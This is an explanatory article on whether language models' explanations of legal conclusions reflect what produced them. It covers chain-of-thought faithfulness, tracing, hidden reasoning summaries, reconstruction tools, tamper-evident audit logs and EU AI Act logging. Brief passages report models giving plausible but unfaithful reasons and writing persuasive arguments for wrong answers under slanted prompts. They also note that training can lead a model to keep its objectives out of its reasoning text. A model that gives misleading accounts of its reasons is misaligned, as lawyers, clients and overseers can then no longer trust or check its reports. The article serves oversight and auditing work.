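# Recorded reasoning and explanations of legal conclusions in deployed language models

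## What an explanation of a legal conclusion contains

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Law firms, companies and courts now ask these models legal questions, such as whether a contract permits something, which offence fits a set of facts, or which precedent governs. The models also give reasons for their answers, often as a chain of thought, which is text that a model writes before its answer. Users at first had to ask for a chain of thought, for example by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, but developers have since trained reasoning models that write one unprompted. The software around the model may also log each step of a request as it runs, in a record called a trace.

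A lawyer who asks a language model a legal question gets, along with the answer, a good deal of text that reads much like legal reasoning. The text may point to the right clause and give a sound argument. It may also explain why the model answered as it did, but a correct citation and a sound argument are not evidence that it does.

### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

Legal inference means reaching a legal conclusion by applying a rule to facts. The rule comes from an authority, such as a statute, a precedent or a contract clause. Law students learn to divide the inference into four parts: the issue (the legal question), the rule (the law that governs it), the application (how that law bears on the facts) and the conclusion. Linna and Linna use this scheme in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) to work out what a court would need from an AI system, and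 they place most of the difficulty in the rule and the application.

Choosing the rule takes several judgments. A constitution outranks a statute, a special law displaces a general one, and the version that counts is normally the one in force when the events happened. A judge relying on precedent has to separate the binding part of the earlier decision from remarks made in passing, which the earlier court did not label. Applying the rule involves interpreting words like "reasonable", which legislators leave open on purpose. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge, unlike a scholar, must still decide, and the side with the burden of proof loses.

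The running example is a small contract dispute. A company has received confidential information under a non-disclosure agreement. Clause 7 requires the recipient, on request, to return tangible copies and confirm the destruction of electronic ones. Clause 9 allows the recipient to hold the information only while the project lasts. The project has ended, nobody has made a request, and a copy remains in a server backup. The company asks a system whether it may keep the backup. The system answers, "No, under clause 7."

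In the four-part scheme, the issue is whether the company may keep the backup, the rule is clause 9, the application is that a backup holds the information and the project is over, and the conclusion is no. A lawyer could argue that clause 7 displaces the general limit in clause 9 until a request arrives, because clause 7 deals specifically with copies and requires their destruction only on request. If a court would reject that argument, "no" is the right answer, but the system has cited a clause that is not enough by itself to establish it.

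### Correct, valid, faithful

The exact error depends on the longer explanation behind the short answer. An explanation is *correct* if the authority it cites exists and is described accurately. It is *valid* if the conclusion follows from the stated premises. It is *faithful* if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. An explanation can lack any one of these properties and still have the other two. The conclusion is right in all the variants below.

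A model asked whether the recipient may keep a backup might answer "no" and explain that clause 7 lets the recipient hold the information only while the project lasts, and the project has ended. The argument is valid. The explanation is also faithful if the time limit produced the answer, and the model switches to "yes" when someone removes the limit from the contract. But the explanation is still incorrect, because the time limit is in clause 9.

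Now suppose the system writes that clause 7 requires the recipient to confirm destruction of electronic copies on request, that the backup is an electronic copy, and that the backup must therefore be destroyed. Clause 7 does say this. Suppose also that the model reached its answer by this reasoning. The explanation is correct and faithful, but nobody made a request, so it lacks a premise it needs to be valid.

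The remaining case has the most convincing explanation, but that explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. The system cites clause 9, quotes it accurately, notes that the project has ended and concludes that the company may not keep the backup. A supervising partner would sign it. A counterfactual test changes one input and holds the rest fixed to see whether the answer changes. Suppose someone rewrites clause 9 to allow the recipient to keep backups for ten years, changes nothing else and asks again. If the system still says no, clause 9 did not produce the answer. Perhaps most of the agreements in the training data require recipients to destroy their copies, and the word "backup" was enough to produce a no.

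Anyone with the contract can check correctness. Validity is a matter of logic, and a program called a solver can check it if someone first translates the premises into formulas. Faithfulness can't be checked from the explanation alone, because it concerns the relation between the explanation and the model. Researchers on explanation call an explanation *plausible* if it seems reasonable to a human reader. A plausible explanation may still be unfaithful. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes this as a particular worry in law, because an unfaithful explanation can present a biased or arbitrary pattern as principled reasoning.

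### Four conditions for faithfulness

"The reasons that produced the answer" must be defined more precisely before anyone can test whether an explanation contains them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. Because an abstraction may leave things out, a chain of thought doesn't have to report every internal operation, only the causally important factors and how they combine to give the answer. The paper divides this definition into four conditions.

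*Causal relevance* concerns individual steps in the reasoning. If replacing a statement with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the statement did not affect the answer. In the backup case, this would be true of "the project has ended" if the answer were still no after changing it to "the project has not ended."

*Causal dependence* is whether the reasoning affected the conclusion at all. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, where the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step and give it as the answer without mentioning the hint. In a legal version, a user might add "our counsel thinks we have to delete it" to a question, and the model might agree with counsel but discuss only clause 9.

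*Completeness* requires the explanation to disclose all the critical causes. This is the condition that lets a reader use the explanation to predict what the model will do in other cases.

*Soundness* requires the reasoning to meet the proper standards for its field, such as logic or legal constraints. It fits poorly with the other conditions, and the paper's statements about it conflict as written. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a few lines later they call all four conditions jointly necessary. If a model misreads clause 7 and its chain of thought reports the misreading, the explanation is unsound, but it is also just what an engineer looking for the fault would want. Read charitably, soundness describes the kind of model one would like to have, whose decision process is both good and legible. But making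 it a condition on faithfulness mixes in validity, and faithfulness is useful as a concept mainly because it is separate from validity. Causal relevance, causal dependence and completeness are enough to define faithfulness.

A model's text can differ from its computation, and Barez and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's structure. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, runs many computations in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single line of sentences. Several internal routes can lead to the same answer at once, and the text follows one of them. Much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. They also discuss a serious opposing view, that on hard problems a model may need to write down intermediate results to reach the answer, which makes the text part of the computation. This is a reason to judge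 faithfulness task by task. The backup question probably isn't hard in this sense. A capable model could answer it without writing anything first, so the written reasons may play no part in reaching the answer.

To estimate how much research relies on chains of thought being faithful, meaning that the reasoning text reflects the model's computation, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought. They had the language model GPT-4o sort excerpts from each paper into five levels of reliance. The top two levels, which held 21.7% of the papers, were for those with a method or safety argument that would fail if the chains of thought were unfaithful. Another 15.2% showed chains of thought to readers as explanations without basing anything on them.

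The 21.7% is probably too high. In a blind human check of 100 papers, the annotator and GPT-4o came within one level of each other 80% of the time, but GPT-4o had put 10 papers in the top two levels that the annotator had not. If the sample resembled the whole, GPT-4o would have put about 22 of the 100 there, so the annotator rejected about half of them. The true share could be well below a fifth, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged in the top two levels. For law and finance, the count was 3 of 13 papers (23%), after extra checking of the labels in that field. That sample is too small to generalize from, since the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 5% and 54%.

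### Ways of getting a legal explanation

*Legal Syllogism Prompting* (Jiang and Yang, 2023), one of the law papers that Barez and colleagues discuss, shows how people obtain such explanations in practice. Jiang and Yang began each question with a short preface explaining that in a legal syllogism the major premise is the law article, the minor premise is the facts and the conclusion is the judgment, and then asked the model to reason in that form. They tried this on Chinese criminal cases, asking GPT-3, by now a very old model, to name the charge.

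In one case the defendant kicked the victim to the ground and took a phone worth 840 yuan. When asked to think step by step, the model split the episode into theft and assault. With the syllogism prompt, it started from the law on robbery and correctly concluded that the crime was robbery. The syllogism prompt reached 68.5% accuracy over 800 cases, against 64.5% for simply asking (a difference of 32 cases) and 58.75% for step-by-step reasoning. It did better than simply asking on seven of the eight charges. Jiang and Yang had picked the eight charges partly because the model already did reasonably well on them. Simply asking gave about 30% accuracy on the full test set.

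Jiang and Yang's error analysis is more useful here than their accuracy figures. In one robbery case, the model reached the right charge but gave an incorrect explanation, citing Article 266 of the Criminal Law when robbery is Article 263. In another case, the model wrote a major premise under which negligently causing serious injury amounts to intentional injury, and this false premise led to a false conclusion. Jiang and Yang present the syllogism as an explanation of the judgment that a reader can verify afterwards. A reader can check the law and the logic in it, but the experiment did not test whether the syllogism produced the charge.

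A prompt can also ask for the four parts of the lawyer's scheme, either all at once or in a series of separate questions. For the backup, the user would first ask which clauses bear on keeping electronic copies, then how they apply. Linna and Linna expect such splitting to help when the steps have a natural order, as when a court must establish its jurisdiction before it chooses the applicable law, but to fail when a judge has to weigh several factors together. Their analysis is conceptual, and they did not test any prompts on models. A model that is required to state a rule will state one, even if no rule influenced its answer.

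Most legal products rely on retrieval. A search component finds relevant passages in a collection of statutes, cases or contracts and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. This helps with correctness because the reader can open the cited passage, but it doesn't guarantee it. Linna and Linna note that retrieval reduces fabricated material without eliminating it, and that the usual search methods look for similar wording rather than legal similarity. The model also may not make good use of what the search finds. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction*, Shui, Cao and colleagues (2023) found that similar cases in the prompt helped models predict judgments, but that a strong search system could do better alone than combined with a weaker language model.

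A system may find the right text and still not provide what a lawyer means by grounds. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a legal answer needs the chain of official acts that gave the text its force, including the act that created the norm and any that amended or suspended it. The contractual equivalent would be an amendment to clause 9 signed last spring. On this argument, a system that quotes the current wording but can't point to the amendment has not grounded its answer. This chain concerns the authority's legal standing, not whether the model's answer depended on the authority. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) conclude that naming an authority is a poor proxy for such dependence.

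Users can also ask a model to assign weights to its own reasons, and it may answer with something like "clause 9: 70%; clause 7: 20%; industry practice: 10%". The model generates these figures as text, the same way it writes the rest of its answer. Tools such as SHAP and LIME instead compute scores for the words of an input by varying the input and observing how the output changes. Even those computed scores need testing. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* describes the usual checks, which mask the words that an explanation ranks as important and track how the prediction changes. A self-reported 70% for clause 9 deserves no more trust than a computed score, and it remains untested until somebody alters clause 9 and checks how the model's conclusion changes.

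### Discovery and justification

A lawyer might reply that this matters little, because judges too may reach a decision one way and defend it another, and legal systems have long tolerated this.

Hutcheson (1929) wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* that, as a federal district judge in Texas, he decided difficult cases by going through all the material, brooding over it and waiting for a hunch. He separated the decision from what he called the "apologia" for it, the opinion that explains or excuses the result. In one patent case, he had a hunch that the device was a true invention and then wrote an opinion to support it. Both sides accepted the outcome. The lawyer who believed in intuition liked the result, and the lawyer who believed in formal argument liked the opinion. The essay became a standard text for the legal realists, who held that formal deduction from rules does not describe how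 judges decide. Their opponents, the formalists, saw deduction as the core of judging.

Wasserstrom (1961), in *The judicial decision*, offered a way to settle the dispute between realists and formalists. As Silveira (2014) recounts in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, the two camps were studying different things. Realists studied discovery, the process by which a judge reaches a decision, while formalists studied justification, the public case for accepting it. Wasserstrom gave the example of a scientist who writes a thousand chemical combinations on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and announces a vaccine. The method is absurd, but whether the vaccine works depends on the tests. By the same reasoning, a judgment should be judged by its justification. In Silveira's account, the philosopher Joseph Raz even said that an act can conform to a norm if the person hit on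 it by chance.

By this standard, the explanation from clause 9 passes in the backup example, whatever went on inside the model, because it is correct and valid and a court could adopt it. This seems right, though incomplete. An appeal court reads the judgment and does not investigate the judge's psychology. The duty to give reasons also lets others examine the grounds for a decision. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* points out that Brazil's constitution makes a judicial decision void if it lacks reasons.

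But the clean separation between discovery and justification has critics. Silveira draws on Bruce Anderson, a legal scholar who argued that discovery is largely a deliberate process of asking and testing, and that testing a decision also takes insight. Silveira divides both discovery and justification into reasons, acts and processes. The reasons in a published judgment may be the ones that led the judge to the decision, or they may be arguments the judge found later and thought good enough. In these terms, an explanation is faithful if its justifying reasons were also the reasons of discovery.

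The realists also thought there were limits to what judges could justify. Jerome Frank, one of the best known, held that a judge starts from a tentative conclusion and looks for premises to support it, but gives up the conclusion if he finds no acceptable argument. There is less reason to rely on this check with language models, since Barez and colleagues review experiments in which models wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers after slanted prompts steered them towards those answers.

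Barez and colleagues also give three replies to the complaint that requiring faithfulness holds machines to a higher standard than people. First, what a person in a critical profession says can be checked against other evidence, such as documents and licences, while people often use chains of thought without any such check. Second, training can push a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its objectives out of its text. Third, the law and ordinary morality forbid searching a judge's mind at will, but nothing similar protects a model's internal states. The third reply is weaker in practice than in principle, because they themselves say that detailed methods of inspection scale poorly. The first seems the strongest, though it is equally a reason to check more. For example, a company that only wants to know whether it must delete this one backup can have a lawyer read clause 9.

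Faithfulness starts to matter when someone wants to use the explanation beyond the case at hand, most simply to predict the system's answers in other cases. Suppose the company now runs the system over 400 agreements, some of which allow backups for a year after the project ends. The system should distinguish these agreements from the rest if its first answer depended on clause 9. But if that answer depended on the word "backup", the system will tell the company to destroy material it is allowed to keep. The company could not have foreseen this error from the first explanation, even though that explanation was sound.

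Bias is a second reason to care. Where the law leaves room for judgment, a system can give a reasonable justification for every strict answer and still be strict mainly with one kind of party. Barez and colleagues warn that in legal applications, plausible legal reasoning can mask biases learned from training data. Reading the justifications one at a time won't reveal the bias, because each of them may be good. To find it, someone has to change the party, keep the facts the same, and compare the answers.

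The recipient of a decision also has a stake in its explanation. Linna and Linna require every step of a judicial decision to be justifiable and controllable, and they argue that if a court relies on an AI system's output, the parties must be able to challenge how it was produced, including the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. A party contests a decision by attacking its reasons. Suppose the recipient proves that the parties extended the project until next year, so clause 9 is no longer an obstacle. The answer should then change if clause 9 produced it. Otherwise, the system may still output "no" with a different clause as the reason, and the recipient will have spent effort rebutting a reason that didn't determine the answer.

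## What production systems record about each step

Anyone who wants to know how a system reached its answer about the backup can start with what the software recorded at the time. Programs record only what developers have arranged for them to record, so developers add instrumentation, which is code that records what a running system does at each step. One line might record when the contract search starts, and another how many clauses it found. Companies instrumented ordinary software long before they used language models, mostly to find faults and delays, and the tools they built then now determine much of what is kept about how a legal answer was produced.

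### Traces and spans

The trace of a request consists of spans in time order, each recording one operation. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common formats for such records so that tools from different companies can read them. In the examples from its *Traces*, each span has a name, a start time, an end time and its own identifier. It also has the identifier of the whole trace, which lets software collect spans from several machines into one record. If an operation is part of a larger one, its span also includes the identifier of the larger operation's span, called its parent. The span for the whole request has no parent and is called the root span.

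Systems record the details of each step as attributes, which are pairs of a name and a value, such as "temperature: 0.2". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines shared names for model calls, searches and tool use, so that records from different systems are easier to compare. Tools are programs that the surrounding software runs at a model's request. A model call must always have two attributes, the kind of operation and the provider. Other attributes are required under certain conditions, recommended or opt-in. The text of the question and the answer is opt-in.

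These conventions are unfinished. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labelled them "Development", and had made no official release from that repository by August 21. OpenTelemetry also asks existing tools to keep using the older names until a developer opts in to the new ones. An investigator comparing two products, or two years of one product, may therefore find the same fact under different names.

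### The backup question as a trace

Suppose the company's system follows these conventions and answers "no", with an accurate quotation from clause 9. The trace might then look like this, with invented values:

| Span | Default attributes | Opt-in or custom attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request (root span), 10:00:00 to 10:00:09 | Name of the workflow | The question, if the developer adds it |
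| Search of the contract | Identifier of the document collection | Search text; clause 9 (score 0.91), clause 7 (score 0.88) |
| Model call | Model requested, model that answered, temperature 0.2, seed 100, 1,850 input tokens, 420 output tokens | Instructions, question and clauses; answer; reasoning text |
| Citation check | Name of the checking tool, identifier of the call | Quotation submitted; result "match" |
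| Lawyer's approval, 14:30 | Nothing standard | Lawyer's name, decision, text approved |

The scores beside the clauses, such as 0.91 for clause 9, measure how well each clause matched the search. The search engine computed them before the model received anything. They are easy to misread as measures of how much each clause contributed to the answer.

OpenTelemetry specifies at least an identifier and a score for each document, but the identifier may not be enough to establish which text the model received. If the parties amended clause 9 and the new text overwrote the old in the collection, an identifier recorded before the amendment leads to wording that the model never received. The record needs to include the clause's version or its text.

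The record of a model call includes two model names because the developer may request a general name and receive an answer from a specific version. In OpenTelemetry's example, the request is for "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". Tokens are small pieces of text that a model processes. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and the seed is a number that sets the starting point for the random choices.

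In this example, the citation check is an ordinary program that looks up clause 9 and compares its wording with the quotation. A "match" shows that the quotation is accurate, which is one part of a correct explanation. Some developers instead have a second language model grade the answer, and the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes fields for the grade and the evaluator's explanation of it. The same questions apply to a language model evaluator's explanation as to the explanation it evaluates.

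The lawyer's approval comes four and a half hours later, after the request has finished. OpenTelemetry provides links for work like this, which starts at an unpredictable time and belongs to a separate trace. However, its list of standard AI operations has no entry for a human decision, so the developer has to design that span. A span that records only "approved" is nearly useless. It should at least identify the lawyer and the exact text they approved. Recording when they opened the text would also help, because approving a ten-page analysis six seconds after opening it suggests that they didn't read it all.

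### Text that the defaults leave out

A trace omits most of the third column unless someone turns on content capture. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* shows one model call recorded with content capture on and off. With it off, the span includes the model names, the settings, and the token counts (52 input and 47 output), but none of the text. OpenTelemetry's Python code also leaves content capture off by default. For the backup question, such a trace would show that a certain model received 1,850 tokens and returned 420, but not whether the answer was yes or no.

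Captured text can expose errors that the counts can't. In one of OpenTelemetry's examples, a model runs a small program to generate a random number and square it. The program's recorded output is "(10, 20)", while the model's answer gives the number as 89 and its square as 7921. These values are presumably placeholders that nobody reconciled, but a reader could find the same kind of mismatch in a real trace from a legal AI tool, for instance if the search returned one version of clause 9 and the answer quoted another.

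OpenTelemetry leaves the text out by default because it is often large and sensitive. A developer can put it on the spans, but OpenTelemetry considers this suitable mainly for test systems or for storage that meets the privacy rules. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference to it on the span.

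Separate storage seems the better choice for a law firm, because engineers investigating slow responses don't need to read clients' contracts. But it doesn't solve the confidentiality problem. Suppose an employee pastes the other party's confidential document into the question about the backup. If the system captures content, the trace now holds another electronic copy, which clause 9 also forbids the company to keep, so recording everything for accountability may breach the agreement the question is about.

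Text can also go missing when capture is on. OpenTelemetry lets tools shorten or filter messages, so a clause near the end of a long contract could be lost. Many systems also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If a system keeps one trace in a hundred at random, there is a 99% chance that it did not keep the trace of a particular disputed answer. To address part of this problem, OpenTelemetry recommends that code for storing text externally run whether or not the system keeps the span.

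A firm that buys a finished legal product leaves these choices to the vendor. The product may show a list of steps, such as "searching the agreement", "reviewing clause 9" and "checking citations". The software may have produced each line from a span when the operation ran, or the model may have written the whole list as part of its answer. The two can look identical to the user. A buyer can ask the vendor which it is, and whether the vendor can export the spans with the text that went into each model call.

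### What providers return of the chain of thought

The format in OpenTelemetry's examples records reasoning separately, next to the answer. In the example reasoning, the model works out a pun on the word "trace" before telling a joke. A developer can store reasoning like this only if the model's provider sends it, and the largest providers mostly don't.

*What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026), a software developer's account, uses OpenAI's gpt-oss models to show where the reasoning sits in a model's output. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models. The model writes an opening marker, the reasoning, another marker and then the answer. Software around the model separates the reasoning from the answer, and whoever runs that software decides who can read the reasoning.

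OpenAI shows users only a summary of the reasoning from the models it hosts. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written when o3 and o4-mini were its current reasoning models, gives safety as the reason. Developers can also receive an encrypted version of the reasoning, which lets a conversation continue without OpenAI storing it. By contrast, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host the open-weight models to return the full reasoning by default.

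Anthropic says it does not show developers the raw chain of thought. They receive a summary of the reasoning, or no text if the display setting is "omitted". In both cases they also receive a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they send back unchanged in later turns. For Claude Mythos Preview, the text is omitted unless the developer asks for a summary, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. *Differences in thinking across model versions*, from Amazon Web Services, notes that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

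These arrangements can surprise people who assume that the log contains the reasoning. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, a post on a personal blog, describes opening the session files that Anthropic's programming tool saves to disk. The author expected to find the model's reasoning but found only a signature of about 600 characters. The post adds, citing Anthropic's documentation, that access to the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement. Anthropic labels the displayed text as a summary, so "not authentic" is too strong, but the file was useless for reading the model's reasoning.

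A summary can also disappear without any decision by the developer. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that one type of reasoning summary had started to come back empty. The reply acknowledged an apparent inconsistency in OpenAI's documentation. A firm that relied on that setting would have had a gap in its records from March 27 and might not have noticed until someone needed a missing summary.

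Little is publicly known about how well the summaries match the original reasoning. Outsiders can't compare them because the provider withholds the original. They also have to guess at parts of the method. Ronacher writes that "presumably a simple model" does the redacting and summarizing. An outsider could summarize an open-weight model's reasoning and compare the summary with the original, but the result would apply to the summarizer used, not to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

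The length of the original chain of thought gives a rough idea of how much a summary omits. OpenTelemetry's attribute list includes a count of reasoning tokens, which a developer can record if the provider reports it. If the model used 4,000 reasoning tokens on the backup question and the summary has 80 words, the summary leaves out nearly all of the text. That may be harmless, since much of the original could be repetition. But the missing part could also contain a sentence like "counsel already thinks we have to delete it, so the answer should be no". A summary that mentioned only clause 9 would then hide the influence of counsel's opinion, even though the chain of thought had disclosed it.

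A lawyer who reads a reasoning summary is two steps away from the computation that produced the answer. The summary may not accurately reflect the chain of thought, which may not accurately reflect that computation. Even if an experiment shows that a model's raw reasoning is faithful, its summaries may not be.

### Reasoning inferred afterwards

Some systems leave no reasoning to record, because the model answers directly. Asking the model to explain itself changes the input and may change the answer. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which asking for reasoning reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on tasks that suit quick, intuitive answers. The paper's method is meant to infer the original system's reasoning from outside, without changing the system.

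Watson uses a second copy of the model, running with the same settings. In one version, the copy receives the original question and answer and fills in the text between them. In the backup example, the copy would get the contract, the question and the word "no", and it would write an argument leading from the contract to "no". This requires a model trained to fill gaps in text. With other models, Watson has the copy generate reasoning from the question alone and discards every attempt that ends in an answer different from the original.

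Watson then checks these arguments against the original system. It hides parts of the prompt, usually sentences, one at a time and reruns the system to measure how much the output probabilities shift. A large shift after hiding clause 9 shows that clause 9 influenced the output. Another language model then answers "yes" or "no" on whether each argument fits the most and least influential parts of the prompt. Watson discards the arguments that fail and summarizes the rest.

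Hiding a sentence in the prompt and rerunning the system provides evidence, because it is a form of counterfactual test. It would expose an argument that relies on clause 9 when the answer depended on the word "backup". But it does not show how a sentence affected the answer. If clause 9 had a large effect, the system may have applied its time limit to the facts, or the strict wording of the clause may simply have made "no" more likely. An argument from the time limit would pass the check in both cases.

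Watson's output is therefore a reconstruction, since the original model wrote no such steps. Rombaut and colleagues describe the goal as recovering steps that "could have led" to the output, although elsewhere they describe the reasoning path as something the original model had and Watson recovers. The second copy also knows the answer in advance or has its attempts discarded when they reach a different answer. If three of ten attempts end with the conclusion that the company may keep the backup, a lawyer would want to know, because they suggest that the answer is unstable.

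The final comparison also has a weakness. By default, the judging model receives the ten most influential parts of the prompt and the ten least influential. Rombaut and colleagues chose ten because it usually covers all of a short or medium-sized prompt. But for a prompt of ten sentences, the two lists contain the same sentences, and only the ranking separates the important ones from the rest. They tested Watson on multiple-choice exam questions and on programming agents, not on legal work. Watson is a sensible tool for finding faults, where a wrong guess wastes some of a developer's time, but no one should give its output to a court or a client as the reasons for a decision.

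### A log that reveals changes

Someone might also edit the traces. A firm accused of giving bad advice has a motive to change the record of which clause its system cited, or to add an approval. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose an audit trail designed for this situation, which they define as a chronological, tamper-evident record of what happens to a system over its life, including the decisions people make about it.

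This kind of audit trail covers much more than one request. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imagined bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank needs to know which model version was running, with which prompt and settings, who approved that version, and whether anyone made an emergency change. In many organizations this information is spread over configuration files, development tools and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals and exceptions as separate entries, with their reasons and limits. For the backup system, one entry might record that a partner approved a new prompt for English-law contracts only. If the disputed agreement is under French law, the trace and the audit trail together would show that the firm used the system outside its approved scope.

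Ojewale and colleagues require that entries be tamper-evident or read-only once recorded. A common way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each entry's fingerprint depends on its own text and on the fingerprint before it. A toy version fits in a few lines. Give each letter its place in the alphabet (A is 1, Z is 26) and add up the letters of the entry. Then add three times the previous fingerprint, starting from zero, and keep the last two digits. Suppose the log records the clause cited, the answer and the lawyer's decision:

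| Entry | Sum of letters | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if "NINE" becomes "SEVEN" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINE | 42 | 42 | 65 |
| NO | 29 | 3 × 42 + 29 = 155, so 55 | 3 × 65 + 29 = 224, so 24 |
| APPROVED | 97 | 3 × 55 + 97 = 262, so 62 | 3 × 24 + 97 = 169, so 69 |

If someone changes "NINE" to "SEVEN" and leaves the fingerprints alone, the first fingerprint no longer matches its entry. A more careful forger recalculates all three, which makes the log consistent again, but it now ends in 69 instead of 62. Anyone who noted the 62 at the time can tell that the log has changed. The last fingerprint therefore has to go regularly to someone the forger doesn't control, such as the client. The toy function is easy to defeat, since "ON" has the same sum as "NO". Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

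Hash chains can also ease the conflict between keeping records and deleting confidential text. The chain can hold fingerprints of the documents, which are stored elsewhere, so the firm can delete the text when required without breaking the chain. If the other party later produces its own copy of a contract, anyone can calculate that copy's fingerprint and check whether the system used the same version.

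A hash chain protects only what was recorded in it. If the software recorded the wrong model version, the chain preserves the mistake, and if nobody captured a prompt, the chain can't supply it. Most importantly, a model's misleading account of its reasons passes every check on the chain, because those checks only detect changes to the record.

### Running the request again

Even with a full trace, an investigator who reruns a request may not get the same answer. Unlike much ordinary software, which gives the same output for the same input, language models usually choose their words partly by chance. Recording the random seed helps, but OpenTelemetry describes its effect only as making the same result "more likely". Rombaut and colleagues also warn that the same model with the same settings may give a different output.

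A single rerun can establish little. Suppose the system answers "no" to the backup question 80% of the time and "yes" 20% of the time, and each run is independent. Two runs then agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Almost a third of reruns would contradict the original run even if the log were accurate, so a different answer does not prove that someone falsified the log. A hundred reruns would be more informative, because they would show that the client received a confident answer to a question the system answers inconsistently.

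The model may also have changed. If the trace contains only the general name that the developer requested, the investigator doesn't know which version to run. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the version that answered but doesn't require it. The old settings may not work either. Anthropic no longer supports fixed reasoning budgets from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, so a logged request that includes one can't be sent unchanged to a newer model. OpenAI lets developers choose how much effort its models put into reasoning, from "none" to "max" on some models. This setting could plausibly affect the answer, but the general attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* doesn't include it, so developers have to add it themselves.

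The output also depends on the components around the model. A new search index may rank clause 7 above clause 9, or a colleague may have reworded the instructions. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that organizations version their prompts, search indexes and tool definitions, and record who changed each one and when. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can also keep the exact model and its full chain of thought. This is probably the best available basis for replay, though the output can still vary randomly unless the firm also controls the sampling.

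### Causes outside the trace

When engineers talk about causes in a trace, they mean that one operation started another. In this sense, the user's question caused the search and the model call. A diagram in OpenTelemetry's specification, titled "Causal relationships between Spans in a Single Trace", shows which spans are parents and children of others. These relationships don't show which of the 1,850 tokens in the prompt made the model answer "no".

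Two systems could produce identical traces for the question about the backup even if one system's answer depends on clause 9 and the other would answer "no" to any question about a backup. In both systems, the search returns clauses 7 and 9 with the same scores, the model receives the same prompt and writes the same reasoning and answer, the quotation passes the citation check, and the lawyer approves. Even with every optional attribute switched on and a hash chain around the log, the traces match to the last token. They show what text passed between the components, which is the same in both systems, so they can't show which system's answer depends on clause 9.

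A trace can sometimes rule out an explanation. If a complete record of the prompt doesn't contain clause 9, the model can't have taken its quotation of the clause from the contract in that call, however accurate the quotation is. It may have drawn on a standard form in its training data instead. If the prompt does contain clause 9, the model could have used it, but finding out whether it did requires changing the clause in the recorded prompt and running the model enough times to separate the effect of the change from chance.

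## What the law requires of records and reasons

A company can choose what its traces contain and what reasons it gives, except where the law sets requirements. Most of the relevant legal duties are older than language models. Some require the reasons that produced a decision, while others require only reasons that would support it, which a lawyer could write afterwards without knowing what produced the decision.

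### Logs under the EU AI Act

Many of the duties in the AI Act, a 2024 European Union regulation, concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically in logs throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

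Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for legal tools, so it doesn't mention the prompt, the retrieved authorities or the chain of thought. But it does require traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and it is hard to see how anyone could trace the work of a system that drafts judgments without the text it received and wrote. Article 12 therefore seems to require logging that text, though no court has tested this reading, and a provider could argue that a trace with content capture turned off is enough.

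Six months is also short for a legal dispute. If the other party to the non-disclosure agreement sues over the backup after two years, a deployer that kept the log for only the minimum period will have deleted it.

These duties don't apply yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending regulation, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain all three articles. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, law enforcement and the administration of justice, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027. The Act will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

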